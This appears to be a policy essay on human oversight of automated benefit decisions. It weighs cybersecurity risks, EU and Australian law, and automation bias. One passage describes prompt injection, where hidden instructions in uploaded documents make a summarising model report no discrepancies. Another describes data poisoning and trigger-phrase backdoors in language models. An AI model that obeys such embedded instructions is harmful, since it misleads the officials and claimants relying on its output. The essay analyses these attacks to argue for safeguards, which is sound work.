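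Other studies mention the danger but justify human control on other grounds. Zidane (2023), in *Automated management decision*, an Iraqi study, lists weak protection against fast-developing hacking and cyberattacks as an obstacle to automation. Yet Zidane attributes the computer's decision to the administration because the administration programmed the computer beforehand. That reasoning fails if an intruder has reprogrammed the computer. Shabaani (2025), in *Automated Administrative Decision-Making in the Era of Artificial Intelligence*, written from Libya, wants human oversight for transparency, fairness and accountability, and the cases the paper discusses involve mistakes and discrimination.

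In Poland, Cebera and Firlus (2024) argue in *Zmiana (?) paradygmatu podmiotowego w jurysdykcji administracyjnej u progu rewolucji technologicznej* that a human must take a real part in every decision. They base this on legal competence, arguing that an authority can use its powers only through people. In *Security of e-Administration in the System of Potential Threats in Cyberspace*, Romaniuk (2026) treats cybersecurity as one of the state's main strategic objectives.

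The lawyers who demand human control and the lawyers who worry about hacking mostly write about different things. The security argument has to connect the two, and it is easiest to challenge on that connection, because a risk of intrusion is primarily a reason to secure the system better. The danger would also remain if the law stopped calling the output a decision, since the 6,000 letters would still go out and the payments would still stop.

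American courts presume that officials have done their work properly and decline to examine how they reached a conclusion. This "presumption of regularity" grew out of *Morgan v. United States*, a dispute over rates at the Kansas City stockyards. If an attacker has altered an automated system, the presumption helps the attacker, because a claimant has to overcome the assumption that somebody competent considered the case. In The Regulatory Review's *Deciding Whether Software Will Eat the Bureaucracy*, Cuéllar suggests adjusting the presumption so that officials must have clearly recognised the risks of automated methods they cannot fully understand. He adds that courts might consider cybersecurity when they review whether an agency acted arbitrarily. But he also calls security problems "just the tip of the iceberg", so he does not make them the main reason for keeping humans involved.

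### False claims and altered registers

An attack looks different to Dahl depending on where in the procedure it happens. At data entry, the simplest attack is a false application. A thief with Dahl's login could apply in her name and direct the money to another account. She would get a letter about a claim she never made, or hear nothing if the thief had also changed her contact details.

Language models allow a newer kind of attack at this stage. If the authority uses one to summarise the documents that claimants upload, a document can contain instructions meant for the model. This attack, which security researchers call prompt injection, works because the model receives the document and the authority's instructions together as text and may follow either. In July 2025 the newspaper Nikkei reported finding instructions to AI reviewers to give favourable reviews in 17 research papers, in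 a form that human readers would easily miss. A tenancy agreement could contain an instruction to report that the rent and income match the registers, and Berg would see a summary with no discrepancies. The claimant would have no reason to complain, since the trick usually favours whoever sent the document. But a landlord who supplied the papers for a tenant could also use it against the tenant.

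An attacker can also change a decision without entering the housing authority's system. The authority takes Dahl's income from the tax register, so anyone who changes 2,000 euros to 4,000 there changes her housing decision. She would get the same refusal letter as when the register accidentally counted her wages twice, so she could not tell sabotage from error. The housing authority could not tell either, because it sees only the figure that the tax administration sends. Other agencies that use the register would receive the same false figure.

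Ukraine has had both lost and false register data. On 19 December 2024, attackers hit the registers run by its Ministry of Justice, including those for births and marriages, companies and real estate. Deputy Prime Minister Olha Stefanishyna blamed Russia and called it the largest external attack on the registers in recent times. The ministry suspended the registers and restored them over the following weeks. In the meantime, notaries could not complete property sales in the normal way because they could not consult the register.

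False entries are an older problem in Ukraine. Property thieves, known there as raiders, have transferred companies and buildings on paper with the help of corrupt registrars or with notaries' stolen electronic keys. The justice ministry has an office that handles owners' complaints. An owner may learn of the change only when a stranger arrives with an official extract that names somebody else. These entries altered legal positions in the state's name, but most were made by a registrar or notary, or by someone using that person's key, rather than by an automated decision.

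### The rule and the model

Lowering the income ceiling is an attack on the rule itself. Dahl would receive a refusal letter showing her correct income of 2,000 euros. If she knew that the statute sets the ceiling at 2,600, she could spot the mistake without understanding the software. An insider who wanted to avoid detection could make the altered rule apply only on certain days or to certain people.

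Something similar happened in American state lotteries. Eddie Tipton was the information-security director of an association that supplied several of them with software for drawing numbers. In 2017 he admitted adding code that let him predict the likely winning numbers on a few days of the year. On all other days the program behaved normally, and it had passed inspection by an outside laboratory. A suspicious attempt to claim a jackpot led investigators to the scheme several years after he first used it. The case involved official software that issued false results under a state's name, although a lottery draw is not an administrative decision.

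Zidane describes a new class of technical employee who enters the data and carries out the steps for issuing automated decisions, and accepts that this person may work alone to keep the work confidential. This is worrying because one insider could then falsify the decisions without a colleague's help.

With a learning system, a saboteur can leave the software alone and change the examples from which it learns. Pilving and Mikiver give the formula for the simplest kind of model, a weighted sum:

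ŷ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

Here ŷ is the result, each x is a fact about the case, and each w is a weight that the software sets during training so that its results fit the examples as closely as possible. Suppose x₁ is 1 for people who live in Dahl's district and 0 for everyone else. Training on unaltered records gives x₁ a weight of 0, and Dahl's other facts add up to a fraud score of 30. If the saboteur marks enough old claims from the district as fraudulent, which is called data poisoning, training might set that weight to 53. Dahl's score then becomes 83, and a system that refuses every claim that scores above 80 turns her down, even though the program code is exactly what the authority approved.

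Poisoning a model may take few examples. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly and colleagues (2025) trained language models of different sizes and found that about 250 planted documents were enough to make each of them produce nonsense whenever a particular phrase appeared. Larger models, which were trained on far more clean text, were no harder to corrupt. Making a model produce nonsense is easier than making it bias a benefit decision, so the number does not carry over directly to a fraud model. But the result is evidence against the idea that a large amount of clean data will cancel out a small amount of poisoned data.

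Dahl can check the lowered ceiling against the statute but cannot check a poisoned score that way, and Berg cannot calculate what the score should have been either.

### From the result to the payment

An intruder in the database can change a grant of 240 euros to a refusal after the software has recorded it, or add a grant for someone who never applied. A thief with Berg's password can do the same through the ordinary screens. If the thief falsifies the decision by using Berg's power to override the software, the records will name Berg, the letter may too, and Dahl will complain to him although he has never seen her claim.

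Signing does not correct any of this. Cebera and Firlus explain that Polish authorities can handle cases with automatically generated letters that carry a qualified electronic seal, which identifies the authority rather than a person. Decisions on pension increases can carry the printed name of an authorised official instead of a signature. Cebera and Firlus say that a human must deliberately verify the algorithm's output, but they accept printing the letter or sending it for dispatch as verification. Someone could therefore print 10,000 sealed refusals without reading any of them.

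An attacker who steals the signing key, or deceives the organisation that vouches for it, can issue notices without breaking into the benefit system. In 2011 an intruder at DigiNotar, a Dutch company, produced more than 500 false certificates, which are electronic statements that a key belongs to a particular person, body or website. Most impersonated well-known websites, and people in Iran were the main victims. Dutch public bodies also relied on DigiNotar, so the government withdrew its trust in the company's certificates and took over its operations. If somebody had used such a certificate to forge a housing decision, Dahl's computer would have reported a valid signature.

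The attacker can also leave the decision unchanged and interfere with the notice. If Dahl never receives the refusal, her three-week appeal period should not begin. But if the record shows she opened the letter on 3 March, she has to persuade somebody that the record is false.

If someone changes the account number at the payment stage, Dahl's grant is still correct but the money doesn't reach Dahl. An outage can stop payments to everyone. In July 2021, malware disabled the computers of the German district of Anhalt-Bitterfeld. The district declared a state of disaster and at first could not pay social benefits in the usual way.

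Deleting logs matters at every stage, because an authority uses them to find out when somebody changed the ceiling and which claims the change affected. In February 2025, a contractor that hosted data for American federal agencies dismissed two brothers, Muneeb and Sohaib Akhter. According to charges the US Justice Department announced that December, Muneeb Akhter then deleted about 96 databases of government information, including records of freedom-of-information requests. Prosecutors say that about a minute after deleting a Department of Homeland Security database, he asked an AI tool how to clear the system logs.

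### What the known incidents changed

Much of the reported damage to public administration comes from ransomware, malware that locks a victim's data until they pay. Suppliers are attractive targets because one attack reaches many authorities. In August 2025 attackers hit Miljödata, which supplies personnel software to most Swedish municipalities. About 200 municipalities had problems, and the attackers later published data on more than a million people.

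Only attacks that change the content of decisions or official records directly support the argument that an intruder could decide in the state's name.

| Incident | Stopped a service | Exposed data | Changed official content |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine's registers, 2024 | Yes, for weeks | A hacking group said it had copied data | Officials reported no false entries |
| US contractor, 2025 | Databases deleted | Prosecutors also allege theft of data | Records lost, but no known falsification |
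| Miljödata, 2025 | Yes | Yes | No known case |
| Anhalt-Bitterfeld, 2021 | Yes, including benefits | Yes, some | No known case |
| DigiNotar, 2011 | Users had to replace certificates | Yes, private communications in Iran | False certificates, but no known false decisions |
| US state lotteries | No | No | Yes, the results of draws |
| False property entries in Ukraine | No | No | Yes, registered ownership |

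The large attacks by outsiders mostly stopped services or exposed data. The clear cases of altered content involved insiders or stolen credentials, and the services kept running. This fits the attackers' motives, since extortionists announce themselves to demand payment, while a fraudster needs the system to appear to work normally. Reported incidents therefore probably understate how often people alter official content, but that does not show that secret alterations are common. None of these incidents is a direct example of tampering with decisions that software issued entirely by itself. The security argument extends to such decisions by plausible inference from the cases involving lotteries and land registers.

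A stopped service is still serious for someone who depends on a monthly payment, but it is a reason for the authority to keep enough trained staff and paper procedures to work without its computers. Requiring an official to approve each decision would not have restored benefits in Anhalt-Bitterfeld, because the official would have depended on the same network.

Smaller authorities may face attacks of every kind if AI agents take over more of an intruder's work. Attacking a small municipality's housing system may not have been worth weeks of a skilled intruder's time, but it may become worthwhile if an AI agent can do the work in an afternoon.

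### If the signature itself can be forged

An electronic signature depends on a mathematical problem that is hard to solve. The authority signs with a private key and publishes a matching public key that anyone can use to check the signature. The method is safe only as long as nobody can work out the private key from the public one or otherwise forge a signature that passes the check.

A weakness in the cryptography that keeps messages secret might expose Dahl's file without letting anyone forge a decision. Such a weakness would not put her notice in doubt.

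If a weakness did affect an authority's signatures, a forger could write a refusal or a permit and sign it as the housing authority. Unlike an attack at the other stages, this would bypass the authority's system, so an official who examined every real case would not see the forged document. Old documents would also become less reliable, because a forger could backdate a permit to 2021. The signature alone would no longer prove that the authority had issued a document, so a court would have to check it against the authority's own records.

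Estonia faced a smaller version of this problem in 2017, when researchers found that the chips in about 750,000 of its identity cards generated keys in a way that could let someone calculate the private key from the public one. No misuse was known, but the government suspended the affected certificates in November, and people had to update their cards before they could sign electronically again. So a state can act before anyone exploits such a weakness, provided it knows which keys are affected.

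### Would the same attack have deceived an official?

The security argument supports a human decision-maker only where an attack would work on software but not on Berg. Several of the attacks work on both. Berg takes Dahl's income from the same tax register, so an altered entry of 4,000 euros would lead him to refuse her too. A forged payslip can also deceive him, perhaps more easily than it would deceive a program that compares it with the employer's report. When Ukraine's registers went down, the notaries could no more work than an automatic system could have. People also forged ink signatures and rubber stamps long before there were electronic ones.

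Officials also commit fraud themselves. Harriette Walters, a manager in the tax office of Washington, D.C., stole more than 48 million dollars through false property-tax refunds between 1989 and 2007. The refunds went through paper forms and human approvals, and the theft took her nearly two decades and the help of others. With automation, someone who changes the program needs no accomplices among the staff who would otherwise decide the claims, and the change takes effect in every case at once.

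The lowered ceiling is therefore the clearest example of a danger that full automation increases. A saboteur could also alter the written instructions that officials follow, but this would work only if a hundred officials who had applied a ceiling of 2,600 euros for years accepted the new figure without asking about it. Automatic signing also increases the danger, because a false database entry can become a formally correct decision without any official reviewing it.

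Poisoned data and hidden instructions do not fit this division. They endanger any procedure that uses a learning system, even one in which Berg makes the final decision. If he relies on a poisoned score of 83 or a manipulated summary, the attacker has influenced his decision. Whether the authority uses a learning system and whether Berg can check its output against other information therefore matter more for these attacks than whether he signs the letter.

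Automation can make the damage easier to repair. If the authority still has the correct rule, sound data and its logs, it can rerun all 40,000 claims and find the 6,000 false refusals in minutes. If a corrupt official had made the decisions, someone would have to reopen each file. But this advantage disappears if the attacker has also damaged the records. Shabaani describes a Danish benefits program that stopped people's payments because of an ordinary programming fault. Municipalities then needed between 30 minutes and three hours to correct each case. At that rate, repairing 6,000 refusals by hand would take between 3,000 and 18,000 hours.

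## The forms human control takes

An authority can rerun 40,000 claims in minutes, but only after somebody has noticed a fault and has the power to act on it. People can intervene at six points, from approving the software to deciding to switch it off. The hours in the table are rough assumptions for Marit Dahl's housing authority.

| Form | Who acts, and what they see | What they may change | Work for 40,000 claims a month |
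|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before use | Lawyers and testers see the rules and trial results | The rules, or whether to launch at all | Weeks for each version, nothing per claim |
| Sign-off on each case | An official sees the file and the proposed result | That result | 10,000 hours at 15 minutes a claim |
| Referral of doubtful cases | An official sees the claims the software sets aside | Those results | 1,000 hours for 2,000 claims at half an hour |
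| Sampling after issue | An auditor sees a random selection of finished claims | Often nothing directly, but the auditor reports faults | 200 hours for one claim in fifty |
| Review on request | A reviewer sees the decision and the objection | That decision, if the law allows it | Depends on how many people object |
| Power to suspend | A senior official sees complaints and error reports | Whether the system keeps running | Little until someone uses it, then every claim by hand |

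### Before the decision goes out

Approval delays the launch of a system but not any individual claim. Testing before approval finds the mistakes that testers think to check for. Testers who try a file in which the tax register lists the same wages twice will see an income of 4,000 euros and can change the program to catch such files. If nobody tries one, the approved program will refuse Dahl's claim. Green (2022), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes more than technical approval. An agency would have to justify its algorithm in writing, with evidence that any planned human oversight works, and could not use the algorithm until the public had reviewed and approved the justification.

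Signing off on every claim would take about 71 officials, each working 140 hours a month. Jonas Berg would probably catch the doubled wages by comparing the register with Dahl's payslips, but everyone whose result was right would also have to wait for his review. Australia's government recently announced 44 million dollars for the automated system that sanctions jobseekers, largely to add human decision-makers who would consider each person's circumstances, according to The Point (2026).

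Referral takes less staff time because the software issues the ordinary decisions and passes on only those that meet certain conditions. Dahl entered 2,000 euros on her form and the register shows 4,000, so a rule that refers any claim where the two figures differ by more than 10 percent would send hers to Berg. She would wait, while a neighbour with matching figures would get a grant the same day. Its weakness is that people must write the conditions in advance. This rule would miss a mistake in the benefit formula, because such a mistake produces no discrepancy between form and register.

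### After it has gone out

Checking a sample of decisions makes nobody wait, and it is good at finding common faults. If 6,000 of the 40,000 decisions are wrong, a sample of one in fifty will include about 120 of the wrong ones. If only 20 are wrong, the chance of finding even one is 1 − 0.98²⁰, or about a third. Sampling does little for Dahl, since an auditor has a 2 percent chance of picking her file.

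With review on request, Dahl has to request the review and wait for the result. If it takes 90 days, she goes without 720 euros in the meantime, even if the authority later pays the arrears. Suspending enforcement during an appeal protects people who dispute a debt, but it doesn't help a new applicant, who still receives nothing while the refusal is suspended. If Dahl had already been receiving 240 euros a month and the software had stopped the payments, suspending that decision would continue them.

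The effect of switching a system off also depends on what the system was doing. Australia's employment department paused one kind of automated benefit cancellation on 24 September 2024. According to the Commonwealth Ombudsman's *Automation in the TCF*, decisions of this kind had affected 45 jobseekers. Pausing cancellations lets people keep their income, but switching off Dahl's housing system would stop grants too, unless the authority kept paying existing claimants last month's amount and settled the difference later. New applicants would still have to wait for an official.

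### What governments had required by 2021

Green collected 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and papers about two controversial kinds of American risk assessment, and sorted them by what the humans involved were supposed to do. The article appeared in 2022, but the survey dates from 2021, so it covers the EU's AI Act only as a proposal.

Twenty documents, all laws or bills, restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means. This was the largest group, but eleven of the twenty are EU laws or national laws that implement them, so the count overstates how many governments reached the idea independently. Most policies in this group let people ask for a human to intervene after the decision.

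Another fourteen emphasise human discretion. Canada's directive on automated decisions, for example, requires a human to make the final decision when the likely impact is high. Ten of the fourteen concern the American risk assessments. Courts use these for defendants, and Allegheny County in Pennsylvania uses them to help decide which reports of child neglect to investigate. The county answered criticism by pointing out that its supervisors have full discretion over the screening decision.

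The remaining seven documents call for "meaningful" human involvement. None defines the word precisely, but Green finds three requirements in them. The official must be able to disagree with the output, understand how the system reached it, and weigh other relevant information. Berg would need the power to reject the score of 83, some idea of what raised it, and time to read Dahl's file.

Green's survey listed Britain among the countries that restrict solely automated decisions, but a later reform gives organisations more freedom to make them. According to Travers Smith's *UK's data protection reforms take effect*, organisations must still tell people about the automation, let them make representations, offer meaningful human intervention and allow them to contest the result. The law firm Stevens & Bolton summarises the regulator's guidance on when human involvement is more than a rubber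 stamp, and that summary largely matches the first two of Green's requirements.

Green counts only human judgement exercised when an algorithm produces a particular decision. This excludes approval, sampling and suspension, although these may do more about a fault that affects everybody. Green also argues that the oversight these policies require mostly fails in practice.

### The EU's AI Act

The AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, treats some uses of AI as high-risk. One is deciding whether people are entitled to essential public benefits, including whether to grant, reduce, withdraw or reclaim them. A model that scores Dahl's claim would very probably be high-risk. The program that applies her formula probably would not, because it is unlikely to count as AI under the Act. The list of high-risk uses also does not mention tax assessment.

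Article 14 is mainly about design. The company or authority that develops the system must make it possible for people to oversee it effectively while it is in use. As far as the risks and circumstances require, those people must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves oddly
- remain aware of their own tendency to rely on it too much
- interpret its output correctly
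- disregard, override or reverse that output
- stop the system so that it comes to a halt "in a safe state"

This gives Berg the means to intervene but doesn't require him to approve each decision. The Act generally requires two people to confirm a result only for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face in a crowd. It also doesn't define a safe state for a benefit system. Continued payment is the obvious candidate for people who already receive a benefit. Halting the system and freezing all payments may prevent further errors, but it would leave Dahl unable to pay her rent.

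Under Article 26 of the Act, the deployer (the organisation that uses the system) must follow the developer's instructions, monitor the system, and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system creates a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must inform the developer and the regulator and suspend use. It must also tell people when the system helps to make a decision about them.

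These duties sensibly combine several forms of control, but they leave important details to the deployer. The Act sets no minimum time per case, so an authority could train Berg well and then give him 400 claims a day. Deployers must keep the system logs they control for at least six months. That minimum covers Dahl's three-week appeal period, but not the nearly two years in which Michigan let its computer make fraud findings alone.

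Article 15 requires appropriate levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout the system's life, and the instructions must include its level of accuracy. The system must withstand attempts by unauthorised outsiders to alter its use, outputs or performance. The article mentions data poisoning and inputs designed to make a model make mistakes, so it covers a saboteur who marks old claims from Dahl's district as fraudulent. It offers less protection against someone who changes Dahl's income in the tax register, because the model then works as designed on a false figure.

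None of these three articles applies to high-risk systems yet. They were due to apply on 2 August 2026, but a regulation of 8 July, which came into force on 27 July (Cooley, 2026), postponed them. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) marks the regulation's changes in the text of the Act. The articles will now apply to stand-alone high-risk systems, such as a model that scores benefit claims, from 2 December 2027, and to those embedded in products from 2 August 2028 (Leaseurope, 2026). The original Act also gave public authorities until August 2030 to adapt systems they were already using. Until the new dates, Dahl must rely mainly on national law and the EU's general rule on solely automated decisions.

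### An assessment nobody can overrule

Since November 2025, Australia has used the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much home care the government will fund for an older person. An assessor examines the person and enters the answers. One algorithm then sets the level of funding, and another sets the person's priority in the queue. The national audit office describes the funding algorithm as rules-based, so Article 14 of the EU AI Act would probably not cover it even if Australia were in the EU.

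A person who disagrees with the result can ask for a review. *Fairer and Faster Government Decisions* (Chaney, 2026) says the reviewer can only reassess the person and enter the new answers into the same program, and that the process may take up to 90 days. This is a critic's account, since Kate Chaney is the independent member of parliament behind the safeguards bill. But the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, agrees that assessors have no legal authority to replace a result.

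A review of this kind can correct wrong answers. If an assessor recorded that a man can climb stairs when he can't, a second visit may change his classification. But the review cannot correct a bad rule, because a rule-based program gives the same result whenever it gets the same answers. An assessor who is sure the result is wrong can change it only by changing the answers, which gives honest assessors a reason to falsify the record.

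The same limit would apply to Dahl's claim. The program would award her 240 euros if the reviewer could enter her real income of 2,000 euros, but it would refuse her again if it fetched the figure from the tax register. If the formula left out a fact that the law required the authority to consider, repeating the assessment would not help.

Scarr (2026), in *Senate Speech*, traces the ban on overriding the tool to page 37 of a user guide for assessors and says that the rule the guide cites does not mention overriding. This is consistent with the Ombudsman's point, since a rule that does not mention overriding does not give assessors the power to do it either. But it means that one of the most important features of the system did not appear in the rules that a parliamentary committee had scrutinised.

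By mid-2026 the department had received 834 requests for internal review, according to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*. Some people whose health had declined asked for a reassessment and were given less support. Aged Care Insite's *Senate votes to reinstate human oversight of aged care assessment tool* (2026) reports that Ageing Australia, which represents care providers, said it had over 150 examples of incorrect outcomes. Providers have an interest in larger packages, and none of these figures is an error rate. But the number of review requests may understate dissatisfaction, because people have little reason to request a review in which the same program processes their answers again.

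According to EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026), the Ombudsman's report of 26 October 2026 found that the department had administered the system unreasonably and had not complied with two recommendations of the Robodebt royal commission, one on transparency and review, the other on independent monitoring. The report called the tool a "technological black box". The investigation did not test whether the tool's results were clinically correct or how often they were wrong, so the Ombudsman's case for an override is based on the lack of a remedy.

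In its defence, the department cited 22,000 live trials of the tool's questions in 2023 and more than 200,000 assessments in 2024–25 that had informed changes to the algorithm. The Ombudsman replied that the trials involved earlier versions of the tool and earlier legislation. Approval before use often has this weakness, because tests of one version provide much less evidence about its replacement.

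The Ombudsman recommended a law that would let assessment delegates, the officials who formally make these decisions, replace a result that is clinically inappropriate or against the older person's interests. The department only "noted" this recommendation and pointed to a narrower process for complex cases. CareVision's *Government Plans Human Review Pathway for Complex Aged Care Assessments* (2026) describes a plan in which clinical delegates could refer a case to the department if the result did not reflect the person's needs. The government expects a review route for exceptional circumstances to open in January 2027 and has promised to publish an independent review of both algorithms in the first half of that year.

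The Senate wants to go further and has passed a bill that would let qualified assessors overturn a result if the tool has underestimated someone's needs or priority. The governing Labor party voted against it, according to *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026), and the bill still needs the lower house's approval. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in late November a Senate committee again called for legislation.

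The government's best argument is that money for aged care is limited and a standard method shares it out consistently. If assessors can only raise a classification, as the Senate proposes, generous assessors will move their own clients ahead of other people's. This is a good reason to make assessors explain each override and to compare how often each assessor overrides, but not to keep a result that everyone who has met the person believes is wrong.

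### A bill for every federal agency

Chaney's bill would apply the opposite design across the federal government. She introduced the Automated Decision-Making (Safeguards and Transparency) Bill on 7 September 2026, and Monique Ryan seconded it. It would carry out the same two royal commission recommendations, according to The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* (2026). The bill's main requirements are openness about where agencies use automation, human oversight and override for high-risk decisions, and a right to fast review, according to Kate Chaney MP's *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026* (2026).

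Her policy paper of March 2026, on which she based the bill, explains how these would work:

- Agencies would publish a register of their systems, with details of how each one works and the results of tests before launch.
- They would tell people when automation played a part in a decision and give reasons in plain English.
- They would assess the risks of a system before using it, and name a person responsible for it.
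- For high-risk uses, a human would have to check the automated decision and could change it.
- People could get a quick internal review and then an external one, in which the reviewer could decide the case without the program.
- An independent body, such as the Ombudsman, would enforce the rules.

The paper covers rule-based software as well as AI, which matters because both Robodebt and the aged-care tool rely on fixed rules. The register would also meet a need, because people who don't know that a program decided their case are unlikely to ask whether the program was wrong. Australia's information commissioner examined the websites of 23 agencies with legal authority to automate decisions and found that only four disclosed that they did so, according to iTnews.

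The human check is the difficult part. Chaney gives cancelling a benefit as a possible example of a high-risk decision. If refusals like Dahl's also counted, Berg would have to examine every refusal before it went out, while the software could still issue grants by itself. This division is reasonable because the people who wait would mostly be those who might otherwise lose money wrongly. But an agency could comply by giving Berg a few seconds for each refusal, so the value of the check would depend heavily on the independent body.

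The bill is unlikely to pass without the government's support, because Labor has a majority in the lower house. The government has asked the Attorney-General to develop its own framework for automated decisions.

### Substituted decisions

When an official replaces a computer's decision with a different one, Australian drafters call the new one a substituted decision. A substitution clause removes doubt about whether the official can make it, because an authority may use up its power by deciding. Joseph Pintarich made this argument when he said the tax office could not decide again about his interest. Without a substitution clause, if a deeming clause makes the computer's refusal of Dahl's claim the Director of Housing's own decision, someone could argue that the Director has already decided the claim and cannot reopen it, even to let Berg correct a mistake.

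The Australian laws and proposals differ a good deal in who may substitute a decision and when:

| Law or proposal | Who could replace the result | When |
|---|---|---|
| Disability insurance law of August 2026 | The agency's chief executive officer | The result is not the "correct or preferable" one |
| Ombudsman's recommendation for aged care | An assessment delegate | The result is clinically inappropriate or against the person's interests |
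| Senate's aged-care bill | A qualified assessor | The tool has underestimated needs or priority |
| Chaney's policy paper | The human who checks the decision | The use is high-risk |

The wording makes no difference to a refusal based on doubled wages, because that decision is wrong by any standard. It matters more if Dahl asks for a hardship supplement of between 50 and 150 euros and the system gives her 50. That amount is lawful, so it isn't incorrect, but an official who knew her circumstances might consider 100 preferable. Chaney complains that the government's planned fix for aged care covers only "clearly incorrect" results. Under such a test, the official couldn't raise Dahl's supplement.

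An official's power to replace an automated decision can also leave the citizen worse off. Unless the law allows only changes that benefit the citizen, as the Senate's bill does, an official could replace a grant of 240 euros with a refusal. Dahl should then have the same right to a hearing and reasons as if the official had refused her in the first place.

The Office of Parliamentary Counsel asks departments preparing a law to consider how substitution fits with any duty to review another official's decision personally. Suppose the law gives internal reviews to the Director of Housing. If the Director has already replaced the computer's refusal with a smaller grant than Dahl wanted, her request for a review would go back to the Director. The statute should send her request to somebody else.

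It should also say when the new decision takes effect. If Berg replaces the January refusal in April and the grant runs from January, Dahl gets three months of arrears. If the grant runs from April, she loses 720 euros even though she won. Backdating still would not help her pay her rent in February. To do that, the authority would need the power to make provisional payments while it checks her income, and to recover the money if the register turns out to be right.

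## How well officials catch wrong outputs

Suppose the software proposes refusing Marit Dahl's claim because it has wrongly doubled her wages. Jonas Berg has her payslips, fifteen minutes and the authority to change the result, but that authority helps her only if he notices the mistake. Laws that require human review assume that officials usually find such mistakes. Researchers have tested that assumption on police officers, judges, child-welfare staff and volunteers.

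### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias, or trusting a machine over other evidence, produces two kinds of error. Berg makes an omission error if he never opens the payslips because the software raised no alarm about the wages. He makes a commission error if he opens them, sees 2,000 euros and still approves the refusal because the screen shows 4,000. Green cites research in which experts also showed this bias.

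Officials miss errors partly because people find it very hard to stay alert for something rare. If one output in a hundred is wrong and Berg spends fifteen minutes on each, he works for about 25 hours between errors. People also relax as they learn that the system is usually right. Users stay suspicious of an unreliable system, so the danger is greatest with one that is good but not perfect. Green draws here on Bainbridge's 1983 article on the "ironies of automation". An authority buys software because it outperforms the staff, then asks the same staff to check it, and their skill fades because they no longer do the work themselves.

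Time pressure makes wrong outputs harder to catch. *Liable, but Not in Control?* (Wagner, 2019) uses the term "quasi-automation" for procedures in which a human does little more than rubber-stamp a machine's results. In one of the paper's examples, EU border guards have on average 12 seconds to decide whether a traveller is legitimate, and Wagner doubts that they get much longer to assess a computer's suggestion.

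Disagreeing with the software also takes more effort than agreeing. If an official can approve a refusal with one click but must write a paragraph to change it, and the supervisor reads only the paragraphs, the official has a good reason to approve it. Accountability can help, because people who expect to answer for a decision examine it more thoroughly, according to *Computer Says No* (2021). But it has to cover approvals as well, because officials who must justify only their overrides will feel accountable for disagreeing with the software rather than for being wrong.

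Wagner lists seven signs of quasi-automation. The official has little time, few qualifications, little support, incomplete information or no real power to change the result, has to adapt to the system instead of being served by it, or bears heavy personal liability. Wagner includes liability, even though it ought to make people careful, because he suspects that an organisation that makes a powerless operator liable mainly wants somebody to blame.

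Wagner treats very rare disagreement with the machine as a sign that an official probably has too little power. This is less convincing, because the official may not be paying attention, or the machine may rarely be wrong.

### What a review has to achieve

Three quantities determine whether review makes decisions more accurate. Let *e* be the share of the machine's outputs that are wrong, *d* the share of those errors that officials catch and correct, and *f* the share of correct outputs that they wrongly change. Then:

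final error = e(1 − d) + (1 − e)f

The first term is the errors that officials miss, and the second is the errors they add. Suppose *e* is 5 percent, *d* is 40 percent and *f* is 2 percent. Of the 40,000 claims Dahl's authority handles each month, the software gets 2,000 wrong. Officials correct 800 of these and miss 1,200, but they also spoil 760 of the 38,000 correct results. The total is 1,960 wrong decisions, or 4.9 percent. Officials therefore spend 10,000 hours on review for a net reduction of 40 errors, or 250 hours per error.

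The same officials would be far more useful with a worse machine, and harmful with a better one:

| Machine's error rate | Wrong outputs | Errors caught | Errors added | Final error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 8,000 | 3,200 | 640 | 13.6% |
| 5% | 2,000 | 800 | 760 | 4.9% |
| 1% | 400 | 160 | 792 | 2.6% |

The table holds *d* and *f* constant. If reviewers are less attentive to a machine that is usually right, *d* will be lower in the bottom row and the result will be worse.

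Review improves accuracy only when officials correct more errors than they introduce. This means *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, where *e* is the share of results that are wrong, *d* is the share of wrong results that officials catch, and *f* is the share of correct results that they spoil. If 5 percent of results are wrong and officials catch 40 percent of those, they must spoil fewer than about 2.1 percent of the correct results. Telling officials to be more critical may not help, because they may catch more errors but also spoil more correct results.

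The total error rate also does not show who is harmed by the errors. If Berg reviews only refusals and can only turn them into grants, his mistakes cost public money but never deprive a claimant of a benefit. A legislature might reasonably accept a slightly higher error rate to protect claimants in this way.

### What the experiments found

Early experiments on public decisions did not find that people simply defer to computers. In two experiments on evaluating teachers, participants saw a prediction of a teacher's performance that contradicted other evidence. They were no more inclined to follow it when it came from an algorithm than from a human expert. But they gave more weight to a prediction of poor performance if the teacher belonged to a negatively stereotyped ethnic minority, whether the prediction came from an algorithm or an expert.

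Police officers were selective in a related way. *'Just like I thought'* (2023) starts from research showing that people tend to stick with conclusions they already prefer. Dutch officers in the study used a realistic mock-up of a predictive policing system. They trusted and followed its recommendations when these matched their professional intuition, and explanations of the recommendations made no difference to their trust. So an officer may well reject bad advice, but is likely to miss an error that fits what they already believe. If Berg has privately decided that people from Dahl's district cheat, he won't carefully check a fraud score of 83.

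Algorithmic advice can also have little influence. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on judges and algorithms, cites a laboratory study in which participants changed their predictions in only 7 percent of cases after seeing the algorithm's. In another, by Green and Chen, people with algorithmic advice predicted more accurately than people without it but still did significantly worse than the algorithm alone.

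*What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) measured both kinds of mistake among the American public and cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point. Members of the public followed incorrect advice from a decision aid in 9.0 percent of trials, and cadets did so in 3.9 percent. These are percentages of all trials, including those with correct advice, so they correspond to the first term of the formula. Both groups rejected correct advice, the second term, significantly more often, which made rubber-stamping the smaller source of error in this experiment. Neither group consisted of officials deciding claims, however, and people who see thousands of outputs a year may come to trust them more.

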